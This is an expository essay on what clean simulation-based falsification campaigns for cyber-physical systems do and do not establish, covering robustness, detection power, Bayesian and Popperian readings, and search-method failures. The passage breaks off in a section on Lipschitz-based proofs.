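# What an unsuccessful falsification campaign does and does not establish

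## What a falsification campaign is and what it returns

Falsification is a way to test software-controlled machines, such as cars, aircraft and insulin pumps. Engineers state a safety requirement in a formal language, simulate the machine and its surroundings, and use a program to search for conditions in which the simulated machine breaks the requirement. The search has a budget, usually a maximum number of simulations. If it finds a violation, the engineers have a counterexample, which consists of a set of conditions and the resulting simulated run, and which anyone can replay. If the budget runs out before the search finds a violation, the campaign is called clean.

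Clean campaigns matter because people act on them. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), a system counts as safe if its failure probability is below an acceptable threshold, or if nobody has found a failure "after adequate exploration of the space of possible disturbances". A clean campaign meets the second criterion only if its exploration was adequate, so much depends on what counts as adequate.

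### The system under test

A campaign tests a closed loop, which is a controller together with the physical process that it senses and steers. According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan's *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers usually build the simulated version from three models. The plant model covers the physical part, such as a car's body and brakes or the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes. The controller model is the software. The environment model covers outside influences on the system, such as wind, other drivers, or the patient's meals. The controller reads the sensors and gives a command, and the command changes the plant's state, which changes the next sensor reading.

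Testing the whole loop can give a different result from testing one component. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulated an emergency-braking system that detected obstacles by radar up to 30 m away and by a neural network applied to camera images beyond that distance. In one image the network missed a car less than 5 m away, but this did not affect the braking because the radar covered that range. When the network missed cars at 40 m or more, some simulated runs ended in a collision.

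A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, on examples or by trial and error, whereas older designs follow rules written by an engineer. Mathematical analysis can prove or disprove some properties of a small neural network. But Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it, so testers treat them as black boxes, feeding in conditions and observing the output.

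Take a car with a learned emergency-braking controller, which receives camera and radar data and decides when to brake. A pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead and starts to cross. Five numbers describe the scene:

- the car's speed, from 20 to 40 km/h
- its distance from the pedestrian at that moment, from 25 to 60 m
- the pedestrian's walking speed, from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s
- the friction between tyre and road, from 0.4 (slippery) to 0.9 (dry asphalt)
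- the light, from 0 (a dark street) to 1 (full daylight)

Every combination of values within these ranges is one point in the scenario space. The simulator turns a point into a run by setting up the scene and computing the positions of the car and the pedestrian in small time steps until the time is up.

The figures are invented, but the set-up resembles that of Dreossi and colleagues, whose search space consisted of an initial speed, an initial distance and the pictures the camera might take. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible values, which is far too many to search. They reduced the picture to three numbers: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness of the picture. Testers simplify inputs that vary over time, such as the position of an accelerator pedal, in a similar way. They commonly set the input's value at a few evenly spaced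 moments and interpolate in between, so the space contains only the signals that this method can produce.

### The requirement and its margin

Many campaigns state the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. In STL, G stands for "always", F for "eventually", and the brackets give a time window in seconds:

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

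F[0,100] (distance to goal < 10)

The first formula requires a vehicle to stay at or below 120 throughout the first 20 seconds. The second requires it to come within 10 units of its goal at some moment in the first 100 seconds. In the same notation, the braking requirement is G[0,10] (gap > 0). The gap is the distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian, and it becomes negative if their outlines overlap in the simulation.

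A bare yes or no on each run would give a search little idea of where to look next. STL therefore has a second, numerical reading, which assigns each run a robustness. The number is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size gives the margin. For an "always" requirement the robustness is the smallest margin at any moment in the window, because one bad moment is enough to break the requirement:

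robustness = minimum of gap(t) for t between 0 and 10 seconds

A run in which the car stops 3.7 m short of the pedestrian has a robustness of 3.7. (For "eventually" the rule takes the largest margin, since one good moment is enough.)

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies the speed formula to a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission that starts from rest. When the throttle was fully open at first and closed later, the speed peaked at 119.6 within the 20-second window, giving a robustness of +0.42. When the throttle stayed fully open, the speed reached 120.2, giving a robustness of −0.21, so that run is a counterexample. The car in the first run also exceeded 120, but the run satisfies the formula because this happened shortly after the window ended.

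### One campaign, step by step

The search program first chooses a point in the scenario space, at random or from a prior guess, and the simulator runs that scene. A monitor, which is a small program that evaluates the formula on a finished run, then computes the robustness. If the robustness is negative, the run is a counterexample and the campaign stops. Otherwise the search method uses the points tried so far and their robustness to propose another, generally favouring regions where the robustness was small. This repeats until the campaign finds a violation or the budget runs out. Methods differ mostly in how they propose new points. Some imitate biological evolution, others fit an approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model suggest each new input.

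To illustrate a short campaign on the braking controller, we assume that the car brakes as hard as the road allows from the moment the controller recognises the pedestrian, that recognition takes longer in poor light, and that the pedestrian walks at 0.6 m/s in every run.

| Run | Speed (km/h) | Distance (m) | Friction | Light | Time to recognise (s) | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
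| 1 | 30 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +31.4 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +3.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |

A faster car, a shorter distance and a slippery road cut the margin to 3.7 m. Dimmer light cut it to 40 cm, and the fourth run ended in a collision. With a budget of three runs, the same search would have found no collision.

Real budgets are larger. The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, allows up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. But simulation is slow. A simulator of a self-driving car typically runs at about the speed of real time, so a single run takes at least several seconds (Waga, 2020, *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*). At five seconds a run, trying every combination of ten values for each of the five braking parameters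 would take 100,000 runs, or nearly six days. With a hundred values for each, it would take about 1,600 years.

### What the two outcomes establish

A falsification campaign tests the claim that the run at every point in the scenario space satisfies the specification. One counterexample refutes this claim, however many other runs went well. This works because the requirement is a safety property, meaning that it forbids some bad event, and a finite run can show the event happening. No finite run can refute a requirement that something good must happen at some time, with no deadline, because it could still happen after the run ends.

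The refutation applies only to the simulated system. Run 4 proves that the simulated car can hit the simulated pedestrian, but someone still has to find out whether the real car would do the same.

A falsification campaign that finds no violation does not settle whether every input satisfies the specification. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define verification as proving that every input does, and falsification as showing that some input does not. In practice both are best-effort searches, one for a proof and the other for a counterexample. When either search fails, they call the result inconclusive, meaning the system could still be safe or unsafe.

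In the transmission benchmark, for example, full throttle with no braking violates the speed requirement, and a human driver would probably try that first. Yet in the competition results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report, uniform random sampling found no violation in ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 1,500 simulations. Anyone relying only on those ten campaigns would have been misled about whether the system meets the requirement.

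A clean campaign returns a list of tested points with their margins. The true minimum over the whole space may be lower than the smallest margin on the list, and may be negative. There is also no general procedure for computing that minimum. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) explains that whether a system of this kind meets its specification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly, in finite time, for every such system. Algorithms do exist for some restricted classes.

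Waga considers it one of the method's big problems that a failed attempt at falsification yields so little information. Corso and colleagues hold that confidence in a system's safety still rises as further sampling finds no failures. We can calculate the increase with Bayes' rule, given an estimate of how likely the search was to find a violation.

### Estimation and verification

Two other kinds of analysis use much the same simulators and formulas, and it is easy to read their conclusions into a falsification result.

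Failure-probability estimation asks how often the system fails in use. For this an analyst needs a probability distribution over scenes, that is, some account of how frequently pedestrians cross in the dark or on a slippery road. The failure probability is then

P(fail) = E[1{the run violates the specification}]

which is the average, over scenes drawn from that distribution, of a quantity equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Falsification needs no distribution. Any point within the ranges is fair game, common or rare, and a counterexample therefore carries no frequency with it. The scene of run 4 might arise once in a million crossings or every winter evening. Between the two lies a task that Corso and colleagues call most-likely failure analysis, which looks for the violation with the highest probability under an assumed distribution. That at least tells engineers which failure to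 worry about first.

Verification aims at a proof that covers every point in the space, including those nobody simulated. One common approach computes a set of states guaranteed to contain everything the system can reach, and then checks it for unsafe states. If there are none, the model is safe, but finding one leaves the question open, because the set usually includes states that the system never reaches. For models with opaque or highly nonlinear parts, Dreossi and colleagues write that "one cannot expect to prove system correctness", and their search runs until it finds a counterexample or runs out of resources. Many learned controllers are models of this kind, which is why much of the evidence about them consists of tests.

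### From "none found" to "safe"

Suppose that the braking campaign has run its full budget and come back clean. To conclude that the car is safe for crossing pedestrians, its developers have to accept four premises:

1. The search would have found a violation if the scenario space contained one.
2. The scenario space contains every situation that matters.
3. The simulator's verdict on a run is the verdict that the real car would earn.
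4. A run that satisfies the specification is a safe run.

Each premise adds to what we can conclude. If the first is true, no point in the five-parameter space leads to a simulated violation. The second extends this to every relevant crossing, though still in simulation, and the third extends it to real roads. We need the fourth to get from "the gap stays above 0 m" to "nobody gets hurt".

Any of them can be false while the others are true. The search may never have tried dim light together with a slippery road and a short distance. A child who runs out at 4 m/s is outside the space, and so is a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, because none of the five parameters describes a van. The simulated camera may show too little headlight glare, in which case the controller recognises simulated pedestrians sooner than real ones. A car that stops one centimetre from the pedestrian satisfies the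 specification, and so does a car that brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

More simulation runs help test only the first premise. Developers who go from 500 runs to 500,000 learn more about the five-parameter space as their simulator represents it, but nothing more about the van, the glare or the vehicle behind.

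## When finding no counterexample counts as evidence

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. This much-quoted remark suggests that clean test results are worth nothing. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore only sample, and they may miss whole classes of critical cases.

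Dijkstra was arguing against treating a mechanism as a black box. In *On the reliability of programs*, a lecture on the same theme, he explained that engineers who study a mechanism's internal structure can sometimes argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, so that a few tests settle a great many cases.

A sample with no failures proves nothing about the untested pairs, but it can still be evidence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input of a function with finitely many inputs proves it correct. When testing covers only some of the inputs, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of them the fault affects. The lecture puts the multiplier's speed at 2^14 multiplications per second. If a wiring fault spoils one product in a million, an hour of random testing covers about 59 million pairs and will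 almost certainly reveal it. If the fault spoils only one pair out of all 2^54, a year of testing has about 3 chances in 100,000 of finding it. A year without a failure is therefore very strong evidence against the common fault but almost no evidence against the rare one.

The probability that a campaign would find a violation, if one of a given kind existed, is its detection power, written d.

### Bayes' rule for a clean campaign

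Let s be the probability, before the campaign, that the system is safe, meaning only that no point in the scenario space leads to a simulated violation. A campaign on a safe system always reports no violations, provided the monitor works. A campaign on an unsafe system reports none with probability 1 − d.

A clean result can therefore arise in two ways. Either the system is safe, with probability s, or it is unsafe and the search missed the violation, with probability (1 − s)(1 − d). Bayes' rule takes the share of the total that belongs to the safe case:

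P(safe given clean) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

If the detection power d is 0, a clean result leaves the probability of safety at its prior value, s. If d is 1, as in an exhaustive test, the probability becomes 1. For any d in between, a clean result raises the probability of safety, unless s was already 0 or 1. It multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1 − d, so a detection power of 0.9 reduces those odds by 90%, while one of 0.1 reduces them by only 10%.

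The number of simulations affects the formula's result only through d, which can be very small even when many simulations are run.

### Detection power on a simulated F-16

Detection power is much easier to measure on a system that is known to fail than on one whose faults are unknown. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, measured it on a simplified model of an F-16 fighter and its ground-collision avoidance system, which takes over and pulls the aircraft out of a dive. Each simulation starts with the nose pointing straight down or slightly past vertical. The scenario space consists of the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the requirement is G[0,15] (altitude > 0).

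They ran 50 campaigns at each of several starting altitudes, with up to 5,000 simulations per campaign. Their search program, Part-X, divides the space into regions and concentrates on those where violations look likely. For comparison, they also ran 250,000 simulations with uniform random sampling at each altitude, which equals the maximum total for the 50 campaigns.

An engineer who does not know whether the system can fail might give it even odds of being safe (s = 0.5). She assumes that if it is unsafe, its failures are as hard to find as those at one of the altitudes below. The last column gives her probability that the system is safe after one campaign finds no failures.

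| Starting altitude (ft) | Search | Campaigns that found a failure | d | P(safe given clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,338.0 | Part-X | 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 77% |
| 2,338.0 | Random | 15 of 50 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 2,338.2 | Part-X | 23 of 50 | 0.46 | 65% |
| 2,338.2 | Random | 6 of 50 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 2,338.4 | Part-X | 4 of 50 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 2,338.4 | Random | 0 of 50 | about 0 | about 50% |

At 2,338.0 ft, a Part-X campaign that finds no counterexample is considerably stronger evidence than a random campaign of the same size that finds none. Less than half a foot higher, neither provides much evidence. The detection powers are estimates from 50 trials. For 35 out of 50, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.81, so the engineer's 77% could be anywhere between 70% and 84%.

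In these results, each extra foot of starting altitude raises the lowest point of the dive by about a foot, so fewer combinations of angles end below ground. At 2,338.5 ft, neither method found any. The failures just below that height are real violations of the specification, but they occupy a tiny part of the search space.

At 2,338.4 ft, the aircraft stayed above ground in all 250,000 random simulations. In the closest one, it cleared the ground by 0.07 ft, less than an inch. But Part-X found failures at the same altitude, the worst of them about half an inch below ground.

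An engineer with only the random results would still have had a warning, because the smallest margin in the random simulations was 61.7 ft at 2,400 ft but only 0.07 ft at 2,338.4 ft. Neither set contained a counterexample, and the formula gives the same result for both because it uses only the verdict. A report that gives the smallest margin along with the verdict shows readers how close the simulations came to failure.

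### Corroboration and severity

The formula needs a value for s, and philosophers of science disagree about whether evidence should depend on such a number. Karl Popper thought it should not. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he called a theory corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it, and he denied that the degree of corroboration was a probability. He assigned universal laws a probability of zero because they cover infinitely many cases. "Every point in the scenario space satisfies the specification" is also a universal claim, usually about infinitely many points. If s = 0, Bayes' rule gives 0 no matter how many campaigns find no counterexample.

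Popper offered a formula of his own. For a clean campaign it reduces to

C = (1 − p) / (1 − s + p), where p = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

Here p is the probability, judged beforehand, that the campaign would find no counterexample. The score ranges from −1 for a refuted claim to a maximum of 1. With s = 0, a campaign that finds no counterexample gives a score of 0.54 if d = 0.70 and 0.04 if d = 0.08, so a claim can be well corroborated even though its probability stays at zero. Popper added that the score is meaningful only if the evidence comes from sincere attempts at refutation, so a developer who picks easy scenarios in the hope of finding no counterexample does not corroborate the claim.

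The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo sets a similar condition, which she calls the severity requirement, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Data count as evidence for a claim only if the method had a good chance of exposing any flaws in the claim and found none. For a clean campaign that chance is d, and she does not use s. In her account, probability describes how often a method would catch an error, which is what Pedrielli and colleagues measured when they counted 35 campaigns out of 50.

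The disagreement is clear when few systems are safe. Suppose a company's records show that only 1 in 100 of its new controllers is free of violations, its campaigns have a detection power of 0.95, and a campaign finds no violation in a new controller. Out of 10,000 new controllers, 100 would be safe and all of them would pass, while 9,900 would be unsafe and 495 of them would also pass. Only 100 of the 595 that pass are safe, so Bayes' rule gives a 17% probability that the controller is safe. Popper's formula gives about 0.90, partly because it assigns higher scores to claims that were initially improbable. On Mayo's account, the claim that the controller is safe has passed a test with severity 0.95.

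Mayo would respond to the 17% figure by pointing out, correctly, that the record of other controllers does not show how thoroughly this campaign tested this one. But somebody deciding whether to put the controller in a car needs to know how likely it is to be safe, and 83% of controllers in this position are not. Popper's score is even less useful for that decision, because he held that corroboration describes past performance and does not predict future performance. Where good records exist, it seems right to use them. Often there are none, and s is a guess. In that case, the developers do better to publish d and let each reader supply a prior.

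All three approaches treat a clean campaign with a detection power near zero as practically worthless, whatever its budget.

### When nobody knows what the failure looks like

Using the formula requires a value for d, which depends on the failure that the campaign did not find. The engineer with the F-16 model would have to choose between 0.70 and 0.08 without knowing which kind of failure she faces, if any. Choosing d is hardest for software. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, reports the computer scientist John Rushby's argument that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas a program may behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. A programmer can easily write a branch that almost no test will reach.

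Böhme replies that typical programs do not look like that, and that some statistical methods do not assume continuity. This reply helps with averages over many programs, but it is weaker for a single safety-critical controller, where the rare branch may be the one that matters.

Developers can, however, estimate d. One method, fault seeding, is to plant known errors in copies of the system, such as an extra 0.3 seconds of recognition time in the braking controller when the light is below 0.2. They then run the same campaign on each copy and count how many errors it exposes. If it exposes 34 out of 40, the estimate of d is 0.85. Software testers similarly make slightly changed versions of a program, called mutants, and check whether their tests detect the changes. Böhme notes that some mutants are very hard to catch and others cannot be caught at all. A change that never alters the verdict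 should therefore not count as a miss.

An estimate of detection power from planted faults is probably too high. The faults still present in a mature controller have survived code review and earlier tests, so they tend to be harder to find than newly invented ones. Known-unsafe variants avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to invent the fault. Developers can use an earlier version of the controller with a recorded failure, or tighten the conditions until the present version fails. The F-16 experiment took the second approach, lowering the starting altitude to turn a system with no known violations into one with many. As the researchers raised the altitude again in small steps, detection power fell from 50 out of 50 campaigns at 2,300 ft to 4 out of 50 at 2,338.4 ft.

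Such a series also shows why a single figure for d can mislead, and why it is more informative to state d for each class of failure. For the F-16 campaigns, the claim "there is no failure as easy to find as those at 2,338.0 ft" has passed a test with a detection power of 0.70, but "there is no failure as small as those at 2,338.4 ft" has passed a test with a detection power of 0.08. Mayo's requirement also leads to stating d by class, since a campaign can give good evidence for a limited claim and hardly any for the sweeping one. For classes of failure that nobody thought of, d remains a guess.

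### Why repeated clean campaigns can add little

An obvious remedy for low detection power is to run more campaigns. If each has the same chance d of finding the violation, and misses are independent, then after k clean campaigns the factor 1 − d in Bayes' rule becomes (1 − d)^k. Starting from even odds, three clean campaigns with d = 0.70 raise the probability of safety to 97%. With d = 0.08, passing 95% takes 36 clean campaigns, or up to 180,000 simulations.

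The calculation goes wrong if d is an average over failures of different kinds. Suppose the engineer assigns a probability of 50% to "safe", 25% to a failure that each campaign finds with probability 0.70, and 25% to one that each campaign finds with probability 0.08. Her average detection power is 0.39. If she used that figure for every campaign, she would put the probability of safety after ten clean campaigns at 99%, but the correct figure is 82%. The early campaigns nearly rule out the easy failure, so almost all the remaining doubt concerns the hard one, which each further campaign has only a 0.08 probability of finding if it exists.

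If the campaigns share a blind spot, meaning a failure that none of them can find, the probability of safety stops rising altogether. Let b be the share of the unsafe cases that lie in the blind spot. However many clean campaigns follow, the probability of safety cannot exceed

s / (s + (1 − s)b)

With s = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the ceiling is 83%. Ten thousand clean campaigns leave it there.

Blind spots come from whatever the campaigns have in common. Suppose the braking controller fails only when the light level is between 0.14 and 0.16, and the search program tries light levels in steps of 0.1. Starting again with new random values for speed, distance and friction does not help, because no campaign tries a light level in that range. Böhme gives examples from fuzzing, which automatically tests programs with large numbers of generated inputs. If an app fails only when the phone's battery is low,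 a fuzzer that cannot generate battery events will never trigger the failure. A fuzzer also records a pass if it triggers a security hole that its checks do not recognise.

To find failures in a blind spot, testers have to change something that the earlier campaigns shared. At 2,338.4 ft, after 250,000 random simulations had found no failure, another 5,000 would have had very little chance of finding one. With Part-X, 5,000 simulations had about an 8% chance.

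## Why an optimization-guided search can miss a violation

On the F-16 model, a guided search did better than random sampling but still missed the hardest failures in most campaigns. Robustness is a good guide when it falls steadily as the search approaches a violation. Otherwise, the search can spend its whole budget in a region that contains no violation.

### How robustness steers a search

Simulated annealing works on one scene at a time. It makes a small random change to the current scene and runs the simulator. If the robustness falls, it keeps the change. If the robustness rises by an amount Δ, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T). The program lowers the temperature T as the search goes on. In the braking campaign, a search at a temperature of 2 m would accept a scene with 1 m more margin 61% of the time. At 0.2 m it would do so less than 1% of the time, so by then it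 accepts almost only changes that lower the robustness.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) repeatedly draws a batch of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by robustness, and moves the centre of the distribution towards those with the lowest values. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have lowered robustness.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness of every untested scene, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and the search picks a scene where the prediction is low or the uncertainty is high. Monte Carlo tree search divides the problem into branches, such as ranges of throttle positions. It gives most of its runs to the branches with the best results and occasionally tries the others.

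All four methods save simulations by mostly avoiding areas where robustness has been high, so they can miss a violation that lies in one of those areas.

### Where the guidance fails

A local minimum is a point whose neighbours all have higher robustness, although lower values exist elsewhere. Suppose the braking controller also fails at 25 km/h in good light, because it misclassifies a fast walker as a cyclist and predicts that she will clear the lane in time. A search that has reduced the margin to 0.4 m at 40 km/h on a slippery road would have to pass through much safer scenes to reach that failure. Simulated annealing can do this while the temperature is high, but rarely once it has fallen.

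*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 iterations without improvement as a sign of a local minimum. A search also stops improving when it reaches the global minimum, so testers cannot tell from the stall alone which kind of minimum it has reached. In the paper's experiments, simulated annealing falsified the formulas between 55% and 90% of the time, so a single search had a 10% to 45% chance of missing a violation that existed.

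Robustness also cannot guide a search in regions where it is flat. One requirement in the transmission benchmark is that a car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it. Because gears are whole numbers, the robustness takes only fixed values, such as 0.5, and most changes to the throttle do not affect it. The language-model search by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found no violation of this requirement in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each.

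Random sampling did little better in the latest round of the competition (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026). It found a violation in one attempt out of ten when entrants could choose how to build the pedal signals. In the competition's other format, where the pedals hold each position for at least five seconds and then jump, it succeeded in all ten attempts, after about 20 simulations on average. The way testers build the input signals can matter as much as the search method.

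Mode switches cause a different problem because they can make robustness jump. The F-16's collision avoidance software moves through a series of stages, and two nearly identical dives may trigger a stage at different moments. If robustness jumps as a result, runs on one side of the jump are little help in predicting robustness on the other. A Bayesian search that models robustness as a smooth function will smooth out the jump, and may predict a large safety margin where there is a violation.

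A search that is guided toward the right inputs can still miss a violation if very few inputs cause one. In the transmission benchmark, exceeding the speed limit of 120 requires nearly full throttle and no braking. ATheNA, a tool that uses simulated annealing, found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, even though it was set up to reward high throttle and low brake values. Suppose that a violation requires four of the numbers describing the pedals to each lie in an extreme 5% of their range. A random point meets this condition about six times in a million, so 1,500 random points have about a 1% chance of including one that does.

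In *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramezani (2022) developed a search that prioritizes extreme values because they often falsify specifications. This should help find violations of the speed limit, but it would not help find a braking fault that appears only at light levels between 0.14 and 0.16.

### When one signal hides another

Many requirements combine quantities with different units. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, discuss the requirement that whenever a car's engine speed is over 4,000 rpm, its road speed must be over 20. Its robustness is

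minimum over time of max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

The formula takes a maximum because the car is safe if either the engine speed is low enough or the road speed is high enough. At 3,000 rpm and a road speed of 25, the two terms are 1,000 and 5, so the result is 1,000. The result is still 1,000 if the road speed drops to 15, so it doesn't guide the search toward road speeds below 20, although a violation requires both a low road speed and a high engine speed. If the requirement is rewritten in revolutions per hour, the 1,000 becomes 60,000 and the road speed matters even less.

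Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the two numbers. Their program works on one part of the requirement at a time and chooses the part based on how much progress it has made on each. In their experiments, changing the units hardly affected the results. They note that most industrial specifications have this form, in which a trigger calls for a response.

### How often tools miss known violations

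*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared four search algorithms on simulated industrial systems. Some systems had conventional controllers, and others had controllers that had learned by trial and error. Each algorithm had 30 attempts per system, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. For four of the systems, the table shows how many attempts found a violation. The abbreviations in brackets are training methods.

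| System | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Nelder-Mead moves a small cluster of points downhill, and SOAR restarts its search from new places. Every algorithm failed in all 30 attempts on at least one system that another algorithm falsified. On the learned fuel controller in the last row, simulated annealing found no violation in 9,000 simulations, while Nelder-Mead found one in every attempt, after about seven simulations on average.

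On several other systems, none of the four algorithms found a violation. Song and colleagues concluded that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. However, *RQ2*, a companion web page to the study, treats the clean results for three learned controllers of a chemical reactor as evidence, "to a certain extent", that the controllers perform well. The clean results could mean either that the controllers perform well or that the algorithms missed violations. The page also suggests that learned controllers produce more local minima, which would make a clean result weaker evidence for them than for conventional controllers.

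Tools have improved since then, but their results still differ. In the 2026 competition, each tool had ten attempts per requirement. The table shows how many of those attempts found a violation of three transmission requirements when the pedals jump between fixed positions. The last requirement is that the car stays below a speed of 50 for the first 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds.

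| Search | Speed below 120 | Engine below 4,750 rpm | Below 50 at low rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| ARIsTEO (fitted approximation) | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| ATheNA (annealing with hints) | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ForeSee (tree search and CMA-ES) | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| GLLMPro (language model) | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimization) | 5 | 10 | 6 |

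Random sampling never found a violation of the speed limit, but it found violations of the other two requirements in every attempt, and at least one guided tool did worse on each of those two. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, and the tools had different simulation budgets. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per attempt, while ConBO-LS had to share 1,500 among all the requirements for a model.

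All the tools that attempt a benchmark can miss a violation that exists, as happened with the steam condenser, a power-plant component controlled by a neural network. The condenser must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. None of the tools that attempted this benchmark in 2026 found a violation. The year before, a tool named FReaK had found one in all ten of its attempts, after 45 simulations on average, according to figures Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues collected. The benchmark had not changed, but FReaK did not enter in 2026.

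Success rates from competitions probably overstate what the same tools would achieve on a new system. The *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule against configurations that use extra knowledge about the solutions, but leaves enforcement to common sense. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered the models before writing the tool's hints. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) chose the structure of their neural networks by trial and error, keeping structures that led to enough counterexamples on a fixed set of problems. Nobody can tune a tool this way on a system with no known violation.

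### Language models as search programs

A language model can apply general information about cars before the first simulation. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues included the requirement and the signal names in the prompt, the main model they tested produced an input that made the car exceed the speed limit in the first simulation of all ten attempts. Their method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements when they compared it with the best tools of the 2025 competition.

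Much of this advantage came from the names. In a separate test, a smaller model needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values, and it failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt included the requirement and words such as "throttle" and "brake", it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average.

The method did badly where common sense helped little. On one requirement for a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the main model found a violation in only one of ten attempts. Random sampling found one in all ten attempts, after an average of 39 simulations, well within the language model's limit of 100. When a language model's campaign finds no violation, that is therefore good evidence against failures a driver might guess, but weaker evidence against those caused by a quirk of the controller.

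Results also depend on the model, so developers who change it need to measure detection power again. On a requirement about the distances between five cars in a line, the smaller model succeeded once in ten attempts, while the larger one succeeded every time. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Four meanings of "complete"

Descriptions of search methods sometimes include a claim of completeness, but the word can mean at least four different things.

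| Notion | Meaning | What follows if N runs end clean |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | The search checks every point in the space. | The simulated system has no violation. |
| Asymptotic convergence | As the number of runs grows without limit, the lowest robustness found approaches the true minimum. | Nothing, because the minimum may still be far below the lowest value found. |
| Probabilistic completeness | If the violations occupy some volume, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. | Nothing, unless we know how fast the probability rises. |
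| Finite-budget guarantee | A stated conclusion holds after N runs, on stated assumptions. | That conclusion, if the assumptions are true. |

On a finite set of points, the probability that simulated annealing is at a global minimum approaches 1 if the temperature falls slowly enough. One sufficient schedule sets the temperature at run k to D / ln k, where D is at least the largest rise in robustness needed to escape from a local minimum. If D is 5 m, the temperature is still 0.68 m after 1,500 runs. It reaches 0.5 m after about 22,000 runs and 0.25 m after about 485 million, which would take 77 years at five seconds a run. Practical programs lower the temperature much faster, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

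Uniform random sampling is probabilistically complete whenever violations occupy a nonzero share v of the space, but its chance of finding one in a fixed number of runs depends on v. N runs find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − v)^N. With 1,500 runs, this is 78% for a share of one in 1,000 but only 1.5% for one in 100,000.

The same formula gives a guarantee for a finite budget if we fix the size of the failure in advance. A campaign of 1,500 uniformly random runs has at least a 95% chance of finding any failure that fills 0.2% or more of the space. A guided search has no such guarantee by default, but its users can get one by reserving some runs for uniform random sampling. If they reserve 500 of the 1,500 runs, the campaign has at least a 95% chance of finding any failure that fills 0.6% or more of the space, however the guided runs perform. Part-X also gives confidence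 bounds for the guided runs, but these depend on how well its statistical model fits the simulator.

### When samples amount to a proof

A finite set of runs can prove that the simulated system is safe if there is a known limit on how fast robustness changes between them.

Suppose that moving one unit through the scenario space changes the robustness by at most L, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. Take a single parameter that runs from 0 to 1, and test it at points spaced h apart, so that every untested point lies within h/2 of a tested one. If the lowest robustness among the tested points is r, the robustness anywhere is at least

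r − Lh/2

If r is greater than Lh/2, this number is positive and no violation exists.

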